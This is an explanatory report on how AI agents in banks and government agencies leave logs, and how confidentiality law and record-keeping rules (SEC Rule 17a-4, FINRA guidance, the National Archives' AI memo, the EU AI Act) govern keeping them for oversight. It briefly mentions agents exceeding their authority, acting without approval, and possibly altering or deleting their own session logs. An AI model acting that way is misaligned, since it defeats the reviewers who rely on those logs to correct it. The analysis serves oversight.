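# Confidentiality and the Oversight of AI Agents in Banks and Government Agencies

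## What an AI agent does in a bank or agency, and what it leaves behind

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as file access, a database, e-mail or a web browser. Banks have begun to use agents to work through fraud alerts and write code, and government staff use them to summarize files and draft memos. Both kinds of institution hold protected data, meaning data whose disclosure, location or retention is restricted by law or contract. Examples include account histories, benefit files and, at agencies that supervise banks, confidential findings about those banks. Banks and agencies must also be able to answer to managers, inspectors and judges for what their staff and software do.

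A bank or agency's duties to protect confidential data and to oversee its AI agents conflict in the agent log, the stored record of what an agent did. To judge whether an agent did its job properly, a reviewer usually has to see what it read and wrote, and that is often data the institution has to protect. A log that keeps only times and tool names exposes far less about customers, but a reviewer can't tell from it whether the agent misread an account.

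### How an agent session works

A language model takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file or send an e-mail by itself. An ordinary program does that work, running on an employee's laptop or one of the institution's servers. The program sends the model the user's instruction and a list of available tools. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs, for example a database query with a customer number. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer or someone stops it. A session is one such run on one task, from the first instruction to the last action.

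The model usually keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program has to send all the earlier text again each time.

In an invented example, an analyst on a bank's fraud team has an agent on a work laptop. The bank rents the model from an AI vendor, which runs it in the vendor's cloud. At 9:02 one morning, the bank's monitoring system raises an alert on the account of a customer, Maria Keller, because the account has received eleven transfers from strangers in four days and nearly all the money has gone straight to a cryptocurrency exchange. The analyst instructs the agent to look into the alert and, if the pattern holds up, to draft a suspicious activity report, the form US banks use to tell the Treasury Department about a possible crime.

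The session takes five calls to the model:

1. The program sends the instruction and the alert. The model returns a query for Keller's account history, and the program runs it on the bank's database server.
2. The program sends the account history. The model returns a web search for a small company that paid Keller, and the program runs the search.
3. The program sends the search results. The model returns the full text of a draft report and a command to save it in the team's shared folder.
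4. The program sends confirmation that the file exists. The model returns an e-mail to a colleague, with the draft attached, asking for a second opinion.
5. The program sends confirmation of delivery. The model returns one line for the analyst: the draft is ready.

By the end, Keller's account history has gone to the vendor four times, once in every call after the first.

In a similar invented example, an AI agent at a government benefits agency reads a claimant's file, including medical letters, and drafts a denial. A caseworker signs the denial. Months later, the claimant appeals and wants to know what the agent read.

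Not every institution sends its data out in this way. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 628 organizations, 352 of them financial firms. Of the financial firms, 63% used internal workflows built on another company's model. But 39% of the traditional institutions relied on on-premises or local cloud infrastructure, compared with 23% of the fintechs. A bank that runs the model on its own machines keeps the five calls within its own systems, but it still has a log full of Keller's transactions.

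### The traces of one session

Each step leaves something behind, often in several places. In Keller's case the traces would look roughly like this:

| Step | Where it runs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and instruction | Bank's monitoring system, then the laptop | The alert; the instruction, in the agent's session file; a note from the laptop's security software that the program started |
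| Five model calls | Vendor's cloud | All text sent and returned, for as long as the vendor keeps it; a usage entry for billing; entries in the bank's network log |
| Account history query | Bank's database server | An access entry, often under the analyst's own login; a copy of the history in the session file |
| Web search | Search company's servers | The search words; page addresses in the bank's web filter; page text in the session file |
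| Saving the draft | Shared folder | The draft; its file name, time and owner; backup copies |
| E-mail | Bank's mail server | Copies in two mailboxes and perhaps an archive; a delivery entry with sender, recipient, subject and time |

Most of these traces come from systems that predate the agent and weren't designed for agents. The database's entry may show only that the analyst opened Keller's account, because the agent worked under the analyst's login. The session file is the most complete record, but in this example it is stored on the laptop, where the analyst, or even the agent, may be able to change or delete it. The vendor may have nearly the same text, under whatever terms the bank negotiated. How much the laptop's security software captures depends on the product and its settings.

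Even a full set of traces may not show why an agent made a decision. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), an administrator can trace the logic step by step when an ordinary database query gives an odd result, but the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion to deny someone a benefit may be hard to explain or reproduce. A log can establish that the benefits agent opened the medical letters before it drafted the denial, but it may not show whether the letters affected the draft.

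### Content, metadata, telemetry, audit trail, record

People who work with logs use these five words loosely, which causes a lot of confusion. The example of the e-mail to the colleague is enough to show how they differ.

The message and the attached draft are content, meaning the text and data that the agent handled. Content includes prompts, responses, tool inputs and tool results. The time, the analyst's user name, the name of the mail tool and the fact that delivery succeeded are metadata, or facts about the event other than its content.

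The laptop is an endpoint, which in security means a device on which people or agents work, including a server. If software on the laptop automatically reports the e-mail to the bank's monitoring system, that report is telemetry. It may contain only metadata or content as well.

An audit trail is a log that an institution keeps so that someone else can later establish who did what, when and on whose authority. The e-mail's entry in the agent log is part of an audit trail if the bank keeps the log for that purpose. A record is information that a law requires the institution to keep for a set time. The e-mail may be a record, depending on the rules for that kind of firm and message.

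A single e-mail can fall under all five terms at once. "Content" and "metadata" describe what the information is, "telemetry" how it travels, "audit trail" why someone keeps it, and "record" whether the law requires keeping it. A bank that routinely deletes its telemetry every thirty days may therefore destroy the only surviving copy of something it had to keep. If it instead treats every log as a record, it may store customer data for years without any duty to do so.

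Metadata can also reveal content. If the agent saves its draft as "SAR_Keller_draft", a person who sees only the file name, the time and the folder knows that the bank suspects Maria Keller of something.

### Who wants to see the log, and whose data is in it

The analyst's supervisor wants to check whether the draft rests on the account history or on something the model made up, and needs the content to do so. The bank's security team worries more about where data went, for instance to an outside e-mail address, and metadata is often nearly enough to show that. Examiners, the officials who inspect banks for a regulator, may arrive months later and want evidence that the bank has its agents under control. If Keller sues, a court may order the bank to hand over part of the log. The AI vendor wants to detect misuse of its model and find faults in it. It may hold more text about Keller than any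 of the other parties, although it has the weakest connection to her.

The log also includes the people who sent Keller money, some of whom may be victims of a fraud and customers of another bank. The benefits agent's log contains the claimant's illness and probably the name of a doctor. Employees appear in the logs too. The bank keeps its log to supervise the agent, but it can also use the log to supervise the analyst, whose instructions now carry time stamps.

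The same person can have reasons to want the log both open and closed. The claimant who appeals the denial has an interest in keeping the medical letters private, and an equally strong interest in a log detailed enough to show that the agent skipped one of them.

### How widely banks and agencies use agents

Estimates for finance vary widely, mostly because the surveys count different things. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, published its latest oversight report in December 2026. A quarter of FINRA's member firms report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). That figure covers any tool that generates text or images, so the share using agents is presumably lower.

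The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked financial firms about agents directly and found that 52% were adopting them. Of all firms, 29% were still running pilots and 23% were at a more mature stage. Adoption was higher among fintechs (57%) than traditional institutions (45%).

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Financial services industry shifts from AI adoption to governance* (2026) puts the share of financial organizations with deployed agents higher, at 62%. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the survey covered 340 IT and security professionals and that 93% of the firms with agents allow them some autonomy. Anjuna, which sells security technology for AI systems, commissioned the survey, so its numbers deserve some caution. In the survey, 20% of respondents knew of an AI security incident at their organization, and another 21% were unsure whether there had been one, which they ought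 to be able to determine from a usable log.

Together, the surveys suggest that roughly a quarter of financial firms use agents beyond the trial stage and about another quarter are trying them out. Supervisors use agents too. The Bank of England, which oversees British banks and holds confidential data about them, has 2,000 agents across 5,800 employees and expects to have 5,000, according to Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*.

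The largest known deployment in the US government is at the Pentagon. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* announced a tool that lets all three million of its personnel build agents without writing code. One advertised use is turning images of controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, into memos. An official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) that staff built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks and ran more than 1.1 million sessions. That is about eleven sessions per agent, so many of the agents were probably experiments. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, sponsored by Google, whose model the tool uses, puts the total number of agents at more than half a million.

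Civilian agencies publish no comparable count. They list AI "use cases" of every kind, from chatbots to pattern recognition. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives 3,611 at 56 agencies for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, with 1,818 deployed or in pilots. Brookings also arrives at just over 3,600, but at 41 agencies and with growth of only 69%, which implies a 2024 total of roughly 2,130. The number clearly rose, but the sources disagree on how fast. At the Social Security Administration, 17 use cases, or 52% of its list, support service delivery and benefits processing.

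The inventory also undercounts AI uses. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), allows agencies to report commercial off-the-shelf products in consolidated form, without an entry for each use. An agency can therefore use an agent that comes bundled with office software without listing it separately.

An agent's log matters more when there are fewer staff to supervise it. The title of Will (2026), *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, gives the view of an IT official at the Agriculture Department. If nobody is there to watch an agent work, most of the remaining oversight consists of reviewing its log afterwards.

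### FINRA's list of agent risks

FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of the regulator's December 2025 oversight report, lists seven risks of agents. Agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority the user meant to give them. A general-purpose agent may lack the knowledge a specialized industry requires. A badly designed reward function, the measure of success used to train a model, may lead an agent to make decisions that hurt investors. Agents also share the risks of bias, privacy problems and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) with other generative AI.

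The other two entries, auditability and data sensitivity, are directly relevant to the log. FINRA warns that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make outcomes "difficult to trace or explain", and that agents may unintentionally store, disclose or misuse sensitive information.

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert repeats the list on FINRA's behalf and describes the agents that member firms are exploring. These include agents for detecting fraud and monitoring money-laundering alerts, which is close to the work in the Keller example.

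For generative AI in general, FINRA suggests that firms consider storing logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used. This is sensible for auditability, but in the Keller session the prompts contain her account history, so the stored log is one more place from which it can leak. The chapter doesn't suggest what a firm should do about that. According to Almazora's summary, the regulator's 2027 report again warns of "limited auditability" and suggests detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, narrow system access, and no access to trading or payment systems. Narrow access eases both problems, since an agent can't log data it can't open, but it does little for Keller, because the agent has to read her account history to do its job.

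## Which agent activity a financial firm must keep

FINRA only suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, but record-keeping rules are mandatory. The strictest in US finance apply to broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. Most of these rules are in the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Exchange Act Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4. Both are decades old, and neither mentions AI.

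The two rules don't apply to an ordinary bank. SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade association, complains in *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025), a letter to the SEC, that other kinds of financial institutions have no comparably strict duty to keep communications. To apply the rules to Maria Keller's case, we assume that her account is with the bank's brokerage arm, a registered broker-dealer, and that the fraud analyst works there.

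### What Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 cover

Rule 17a-3 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, 2003) lists the records that a broker-dealer must create. They include a blotter, which is a daily record of every purchase and sale, a ledger for each customer's account, and a memorandum of each order. The duty falls on the firm, so it needs the same memorandum whether an agent or an employee places the order.

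Rule 17a-4 sets how long the firm must keep these records. It also covers documents that a firm has no duty to create but must keep once they exist, most importantly communications. The current text, eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires a broker-dealer to keep every communication it receives or sends that relates "to its business as such", including memos between offices, along with any approvals.

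These are the periods most likely to matter for an agent's work:

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Blotters and customer ledgers | 6 years |
| Order memoranda | 3 years |
| Communications relating to the business as such | 3 years |
| Internal audit working papers | 3 years |
| Compliance and supervisory manuals | 3 years after the firm stops using them |
| Reports for reviewing unusual activity in customer accounts | 18 months, unless the firm can reproduce them promptly |
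| Documentation of detected unauthorized access to customer information | 3 years |

None of the categories covers a computer program's log as such. Only the parts of an agent log that fit a category are records, and only the communications category might cover a whole session.

### The two permitted ways to store a record

Before the SEC changed the rule in 2022, a broker-dealer that kept its records electronically had to use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, known in the industry as WORM ("write once, read many"). The SEC's release in the Federal Register (2022) added an alternative. A firm may now use a system that allows changes, provided that the system keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of them. The trail has to capture:

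- every change to the record and every deletion, even of a part of it
- the date and time of each action that creates, changes or deletes the record
- the identity of the individual who took that action, "if applicable"
- anything else the firm needs to show that the record is authentic and to recreate the original after a change.

With either method, the system must check automatically that it stores records completely and accurately. It must also have a backup or similar redundancy and be able to export records in a form that people can read. Rule 17a-4(i) adds conditions for records that an outside vendor holds.

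The audit trail in this rule covers only what happens to a record after the firm stores it, not everything an agent did in its session. If the agent rewrote a stored memo about Keller, the trail would have to show both versions and the time of the change, but not which transactions the agent had read beforehand. It might not even show that an agent was involved, because the rule requires the trail to identify an "individual", and the agent uses the analyst's login.

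Both methods also make it hard to remove protected data later. WORM storage prevents any edits. In an audit-trail system, an employee can delete Keller's account number from a stored prompt, but the system has to keep enough information to restore it. A firm that treats its session files as records therefore has to decide what goes into them before storing them.

### Whether a prompt is a communication

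*AI Prompts and Responses*, by Diamond and Sheridan, describes a hypothetical compliance officer who uses a personal ChatGPT account to draft a supervisory procedure. The firm adopts the draft, which turns out to lack key elements. When FINRA asks who wrote it, the officer has kept neither the prompts nor the responses. The firm clearly has to keep the procedure, but it had to keep the exchange with ChatGPT only if it was a communication and related to the firm's business as such.

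The simplest argument against keeping prompts is that a communication has to be between people, and a prompt is a command to software. Firms don't generally keep similar commands, such as spreadsheet formulas or research database queries, as communications.

Diamond and Sheridan reply that the AI vendor's employees are at the other end, because they maintain and monitor the system and sometimes review what users type. They also cite United States v. Heppner, a February 2026 decision in which a federal court in New York refused to treat documents from a generative AI system as privileged, even though the defendant later gave them to a lawyer. In their view, that result would be possible only if there were human viewers.

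That goes too far, because someone can lose a claim to confidentiality by giving material to an outsider who is free to use it, even if nobody there reads it. The reply would also turn every web search into correspondence, since search companies have employees too. And it would make Keller's session a record if the firm rented the model from a vendor but not if it ran the same model on its own server, although the agent would do identical work in both cases.

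Another argument for keeping prompts is that they look like correspondence, since people and models write to each other in ordinary language, but this argument is weak under the SEC's test. According to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026), a 2001 SEC release made the content and audience of a message decisive and its medium irrelevant. The analyst's instruction is plainly about a customer, but its audience is a program. FINRA already holds firms responsible for their communications whether a human or an AI system produces them, and expects them to keep what a chatbot tells investors. In those cases, however, an investor reads the result.

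The weakest argument against retention is based on the rule's wording. The rule expressly includes "inter-office memoranda and communications", so perhaps those are the only one-sided writings a firm has to keep. But lawyers usually read "including" as introducing examples, and "communications" is as broad as the term it is supposed to limit.

The best argument for keeping prompts is based on the purpose of Rule 17a-4. Diamond and Sheridan compare prompts to compliance work papers because prompts show what an employee asked, how carefully they checked the answer and where they took shortcuts. A firm that deletes prompts can hide all this from an examiner, but the rule doesn't require firms to keep everything an examiner would find useful. For example, telephone calls also show how people reached decisions, but the rule covers recordings of them only in limited cases involving swaps.

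The text alone is probably best read to mean that an employee's exchange with an internal AI tool is not a communication, but that anything the tool produces and the firm then sends is one. No court or regulator has confirmed this reading, so a firm that relies on it is taking a risk.

### Whether it concerns the "business as such"

Even if a prompt is a communication, a firm can argue that it falls outside the "business as such" because a broker-dealer's business is trading securities, not drafting compliance procedures or checking accounts for fraud. Sidley notes that the phrase has been in the rule since 1961 without a definition. FINRA's *Books and Records* gives examples such as e-mails, text messages and interactive blogs, but these are channels of communication and don't show which topics the phrase covers.

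SEC v. Arete Wealth Management is the main court decision on the phrase "business as such." The SEC accuses representatives of Arete, a broker-dealer, of selling investors shares in a fraudulent oil and gas offering and using text messages to hide the solicitations. It charged the firm only with failing to keep the required records. Arete replied that the phrase was unconstitutionally vague, that no court had ever interpreted it and that the SEC had used a series of settlements to stretch it to cover texts. In February 2026, a federal judge in Illinois let the recordkeeping charge go ahead but dismissed some of the other claims (Perera, 2026, *Arete Wealth, GC Can't Slip SEC Claims In Offering Fraud Suit*).

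The judge could hardly imagine the phrase meaning anything except broker-dealer matters. Choe and Patrone (2026) report in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* that the texts concerned customer solicitations, investments, approvals and fundraising, which made the case easy. Arete also cited SEC commissioners' criticism of the rule, and was told that "the rules say what they say" for now.

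Arete is an early ruling by one trial court about texts between people, so it doesn't decide whether a prompt is a communication. But it makes a deletion much harder to defend by arguing that nobody knows what "business as such" means. The rest of Rule 17a-4 also weakens the argument that compliance work falls outside the phrase, because it lists internal audit working papers among the documents that can relate to the business as such. If checking the firm's own books can qualify, checking the money that passes through Keller's account probably can too.

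### Tool calls and messages between agents

Most of an agent's session involves no exchange with a person. In Keller's case, only the analyst's instruction and the closing line did.

The comparison with software commands is most convincing for tool calls. A database query with Keller's customer number isn't a message to anybody. But a call can still produce a record. The call that e-mailed the colleague produced an e-mail, which the firm has to keep like any other. A firm that captures what the calls produce in its usual archives can comply without keeping the calls themselves, but it should check that the archives do capture it. An agent that posts to a chat service through a programming interface may bypass software that the firm set up to copy what employees type.

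Tool results are mostly copies. The firm must keep Keller's ledger for six years, but the rule does not require it to keep every copy an agent makes.

Messages between agents are harder to classify. Larger systems divide a task among several agents that send each other instructions and findings in plain English. If one agent had studied Keller's transfers and sent a summary to another that wrote the draft, the summary would read like an inter-office memo, but it would have no human author or reader. SIFMA argues that AI inputs and outputs aren't communications because they don't pass between natural persons. The current rule has no such condition. It covers communications sent "by the member, broker or dealer", meaning the firm, and a firm can presumably send a message through an agent as well as through an employee.

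That wording applies most strongly when the other agent belongs to someone else. If a broker-dealer's agent negotiates the terms of a trade with another firm's agent, the broker-dealer has sent and received messages about its core business, and it is hard to see why it could delete them. Choe and Patrone list agents' communications with customers and investors among the records firms now have to deal with. The case for keeping messages between a firm's own agents is weaker, because they resemble intermediate steps in one program.

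### What regulators have told firms

PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports that a panel of securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers concluded in July 2026 that neither the SEC nor FINRA has ruled on which agent activity a firm must keep. The panelists added that existing rules generally apply whether a human or an AI system did the work. But equal treatment doesn't by itself turn an agent's intermediate steps into records, because a human analyst's private reasoning and discarded notes are not communications either.

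FINRA says that monitoring "may include" prompt and output logs, and it suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) reports that in January 2026 FINRA asked firms to share how they were approaching the technology. According to Almazora, the activity logs in FINRA's 2027 report are also only a suggestion.

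Some lawyers interpret this more strictly. In *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI*, the law firm Snell & Wilmer tells clients that they must be able to reconstruct an agent's full chain of activity and must preserve the underlying telemetry, not just the outputs. FINRA's chapter on generative AI contains no such requirement. But FINRA also examines these firms, so a compliance officer may be reluctant to ignore a suggestion two years in a row.

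The SEC has said less, and it withdrew a 2023 proposal that might have expanded recordkeeping in response to AI. Choe and Patrone report that the head of its investment management division has acknowledged that AI-generated records add to the confusion over the rules. Diamond and Sheridan doubt that either regulator will do more than repeat that the rules are technology-neutral. They advise cautious firms to limit staff to approved AI tools that preserve prompts and responses.

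### Why firms keep more than they have to

A firm that could probably delete its prompts has a strong financial reason to keep them. In December 2021 the SEC began a series of cases over "off-channel" messages, which are business messages that employees send through apps their firm doesn't archive, such as WhatsApp. JPMorgan paid $125 million in the first case. Choe and Patrone count roughly 100 cases and more than $2 billion in fines by January 2025. SIFMA counts over 90 cases and $2.2 billion. Sidley gives only $1.1 billion for the SEC and FINRA together, but its total starts in 2022 and may cover fewer cases.

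SIFMA complains that the SEC gave firms no credit for good-faith efforts to comply. Under that approach, a firm can lose millions by deleting a message it should have kept, so it has reason to keep useless messages too, which takes only a little storage. A firm that weighs only these two factors overlooks its customers, whose data stays in the archive whether or not the message was useful.

The SEC has brought no similar cases since January 2025, and its current chairman, Paul Atkins, has criticized the earlier ones. But the agency has refused to reopen old settlements and has continued to pursue Arete. Early in 2026, FINRA fined another broker-dealer $750,000 over off-channel messages. A stricter SEC may also take over before the three-year retention period for today's messages ends.

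SIFMA tried to measure the effect through what it calls "small informal surveys" of its members, published in *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026). It found that 44% of firms had not permanently deleted communications they had judged unnecessary to keep, even where they had a policy for destroying documents. Annual storage costs for broker-dealers ranged from $80,000 to about $37 million per firm. Large firms reported keeping 28 million communications on a typical weekday. SIFMA converts this to more than a trillion a year, but the correct total is about seven billion, so its figure is more than a hundred times too high.

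The surveys come from SIFMA, a lobby group that wants looser rules and doesn't say how many firms answered. The finding about deletion is still believable, because it is what we would expect given the penalties. Agents are likely to increase the volume of stored records. For example, a firm that archives every model call in Keller's session stores her account history four times.

### SIFMA's proposals and the SEC's plans

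SIFMA wants the SEC to drop the phrase "business as such" and limit the duty to communications that relate substantively to securities business. Firms with reasonable retention policies would get a safe harbor from liability if they missed a record. The proposal would exclude all inputs to and outputs from AI tools. Firms would have to keep internal messages only if they passed between several employees whom FINRA's rules require to register. In the surveys, firms estimated that narrower rules on internal messages would remove 10% to 45% of their communications from the requirement.

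This would mostly improve customers' privacy, though SIFMA's argument is about cost and its 2026 letter doesn't mention privacy. It could also leave a gap, because SIFMA's draft covers messages between a registered person and a customer, and an agent isn't a registered person. If an agent wrote to Keller by itself, the firm could argue that it had no duty to keep the message, even though an investor received it. The SEC could close the gap by treating an agent's messages as those of the employee responsible for the agent.

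In July 2026 the SEC published an agenda with two recordkeeping proposals, one for broker-dealers and one for investment advisers. Sidley reports that the agenda labels both deregulatory. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reports that the broker-dealer proposal would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such", and gives October 2026 as the target date for both proposals. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026) links the clarification to the off-channel cases, while *SEC 2026 Agenda*, from the law firm Proskauer, links it to newer channels such as electronic messaging. None of these summaries indicates that the SEC will address prompts or agents.

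Neither proposal appears to have come out by early December 2026. The SEC may still issue them, since a proposal on executive pay that was also due in October came out in mid-November, according to Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*. Even if the proposals came out soon, they would need a public comment period and a final vote, so firms will have to work with the present text for some time.

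### Rules that require logs directly

Some rules require logs whether or not they count as communications. New York's cybersecurity regulation applies to banks, insurers and other companies licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services. Under its section on audit trails, 23 NYCRR 500.06, a company must have systems that can reconstruct material financial transactions, and must keep those records for at least five years. It must also have audit trails for detecting and responding to cybersecurity events that could materially harm its operations, and must keep those for at least three years. The extent of both duties depends on the company's own risk assessment.

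If an agent transfers money, the New York rule may require a log detailed enough to reconstruct the transfer. If the agent only reads accounts, as in Keller's case, the rule's cybersecurity part is the relevant one, and a list of which accounts the agent opened and when may well be enough. The rule doesn't specifically require firms to keep the text of prompts.

The European Union's AI Act takes a different route and attaches logging to certain high-risk uses of AI. One is assessing people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores. The Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from that category, so an agent that scores loan applications is covered and one like Keller's is not. Three articles set out the duties:

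- Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system performs in use.
- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organization that uses the system.

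Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires of them. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring agent on a vendor's model would normally be both provider and deployer, so it can't leave the logging to the vendor.

For credit scoring, Article 12 describes what the log is for but doesn't specify its exact contents, so a bank has some room to log events without copying an applicant's whole file. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for this group of uses.

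### The Keller session under these rules

For the brokerage arm's fraud team, the US rules produce roughly this result:

| Status | Part of the session | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Must keep | E-mail to the colleague, with the draft | Internal communication about a customer's account; 3 years |
| Must keep | Keller's account ledger | Rule 17a-3 requires it; 6 years |
| Must keep | The alert, if it is part of a report for reviewing unusual activity | 18 months, unless the firm can reproduce it |
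| Must keep | The suspicious activity report, if the firm files it, and its supporting documents | Anti-money-laundering rules; 5 years |
| Arguable | The analyst's instruction and the model's responses | Possibly communications |
| Arguable | Web pages that the agent read | Possibly supporting documents |
| Need not keep | Repeated copies of the account history | The original is in the ledger |
| Need not keep | Query text, search words and delivery confirmation | Commands and status messages, though New York's rule may require access entries |

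The anti-money-laundering rules could matter more here than the dispute over whether prompts are communications. Treasury Department guidance from 2007 defines supporting documents broadly, as whatever helped the firm decide that it had to file a report. If the analyst files the report because of what the agent found, the session file arguably meets that definition, and the firm would have to keep it for five years even if no prompt counts as a communication.

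## When agent activity becomes a government record

Whether a US federal agency has to keep a document depends largely on how people use it, while for a broker-dealer it depends mostly on the document's type. If a caseworker relies on an AI system's answer to decide a claim, the answer is probably a federal record. The agency can usually delete an answer that nobody uses.

The Federal Records Act determines what agencies must document and when they may destroy those records. On 21 August 2026 the National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, sent agencies a memorandum on how to apply the Act to AI. The memorandum doesn't cover privacy, security or the disclosure of evidence in lawsuits, as Fischer (2026) points out in the cover note, *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers*. An agency that follows it can therefore still break another law by deleting a log.

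### The definition of a federal record

Under 44 U.S.C. 3301, information must meet two conditions to be a federal record. An agency must have made or received it under federal law or in connection with public business. It must also be "preserved or appropriate for preservation", either as evidence of the agency's decisions and other activities or because the data in it is valuable. The format doesn't matter, so a database entry can qualify just as a letter can.

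The memo itself, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, explains the main words of the definition:

- "Made" means that the agency, its employees or its contractors created the information in the course of official duties.
- "Received" means that agency staff, or someone acting for them, accepted or collected it.
- "Preserved" means that the agency filed or stored it systematically.
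- "Appropriate for preservation" means that the agency should keep it, even if none of its retention policies mentions it.

What an AI agent writes while doing an agency's work is presumably still something the agency made, even though the agent is neither an employee nor a contractor.

The explanation of "received" matters most for agencies that rent a model. Text that a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude generates and merely stores is not necessarily "received". To receive it, the agency has to download it or otherwise capture it in its own systems, and use it for official purposes. The vendor of the benefits agent's model could therefore hold a complete copy of a session that is not a federal record.

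The memo illustrates "preserved" with the example of staff who answer freedom-of-information requests. An agency may require these staff to file the prompts they used to search for documents, because it may later have to explain the search in a sworn declaration.

The phrase "appropriate for preservation" prevents an agency from avoiding the Act by not saving material. But the memo's explanation of the phrase is partly circular, because under it an agency should treat material as a record if the agency determines that it needs the material for legal or business reasons. Each agency is mainly responsible for deciding this, so an agency that doesn't recognize the need may keep nothing.

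### The six factors

The National Archives lists six circumstances that point towards a record:

1. The agency used the information in official business.
2. It relied on the information in making a decision.
3. Staff circulated it to others.
4. The agency integrated it into its systems.
5. The agency had control over it.
6. The agency has some other legal or business reason to keep it.

The memo doesn't rank these factors or specify how many are enough. Its examples suggest that use matters most. A prompt is likely to be a record if the agency saves it in its own system and an employee either circulates it or uses it for more than personal convenience. An AI summary of a meeting is likely to be a record once colleagues receive it, but not if one participant keeps it as a reminder. Research results that nobody acts on are likely not records.

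Under a broader test, a very large number of prompts would count as records. An official quoted in FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* put the number of AI users across government at more than 3.4 million in May 2026. If all their prompts were records, agencies would need formal authority to delete even trivial ones, such as an abandoned question about a spreadsheet.

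Under the memo, a commercial product such as Gemini is not a record, but software that an agency builds or significantly modifies is. It's unclear which category includes the agents that Pentagon staff build without writing code, largely by giving a commercial model instructions and access to tools. Those instructions probably ought to count as records, because a reviewer needs them to tell whether an agent exceeded them.

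### Audit trails and the two scenarios

The National Archives uses "audit trail" in two senses. One is a history of prompts and results that an individual user can switch on or off. If the user keeps the history only to refresh their memory, and nobody else receives it or bases a decision on it, it is likely a personal file and not a record.

A log of everything employees do on their work devices, including in AI systems, does not become a government record through "mere retention of the audit trail within the AI system." It becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it and uses it to conduct an investigation.

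For example, an employee exploring topics for a white paper might ask an AI platform some questions and turn on the audit trail in case she needs the answers again. If her assignment then changes and she never saves the exchange in an agency system, shares it or uses it in her research, the exchange is likely not a record.

In the other scenario, an agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform. Its security department suspects an employee of misusing resources, captures that person's log for a certain period and investigates. The agency's filing rules require reports of internet activity used in an investigation to go into the case file, so the captured log becomes a federal record.

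Both cases are easy because nobody used the white paper research, and the agency's own rules already required it to keep the investigator's evidence. The investigation concerns an employee's conduct rather than the quality of the AI system's work. Neither case involves an official relying on an AI system that may have made a mistake, which is the situation that matters most for oversight.

### When an agency may destroy what it has

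An agency doesn't need permission from the National Archives to delete material that isn't a record. To destroy a record, it needs a records schedule, a document approved by the Archives that sets how long to keep each type of record. The General Records Schedules (GRS) cover types that many agencies have in common.

The memo gives the rules for short-lived records, and the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 3.2* (2023) gives those for security records:

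| Type of record | Schedule | When the agency may destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| Transitory: needed for less than 180 days, and not for legal or financial obligations | GRS 5.2, item 010 | When it no longer needs the record |
| Intermediary: used to create a later record | GRS 5.2, item 020 | Once the later record exists |
| System access records, including audit trail files, for ordinary systems | GRS 3.2, item 030 | When business use ends |
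| The same for highly sensitive, potentially vulnerable systems | GRS 3.2, item 031 | 6 years after a password change or the closing of the account |
| Full packet captures, which are complete copies of network traffic | GRS 3.2, item 035 | After 72 hours |
| Cybersecurity event logs | GRS 3.2, item 036 | After 30 months |

Each agency decides which of its systems are highly sensitive, according to the National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 3.2, Information Systems Security Records*. One agency could therefore keep an AI agent's access logs for a few weeks while another keeps the logs of an identical agent for more than six years.

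Packet captures can contain the text that people and agents send, and they have by far the shortest fixed retention period. In its appraisal, the National Archives considered this period reasonable because of the data's volume and short-term usefulness, not because of privacy.

An agent log doesn't fit these categories well. GRS 3.2 excludes the data and content of the protected systems, so it may cover the log entry showing that the benefits agent opened a medical letter, but not a copy of the letter in the same log. For AI outputs, the memo tells agencies to use whatever schedule fits the product, so an e-mail that an agent wrote falls under the e-mail schedule.

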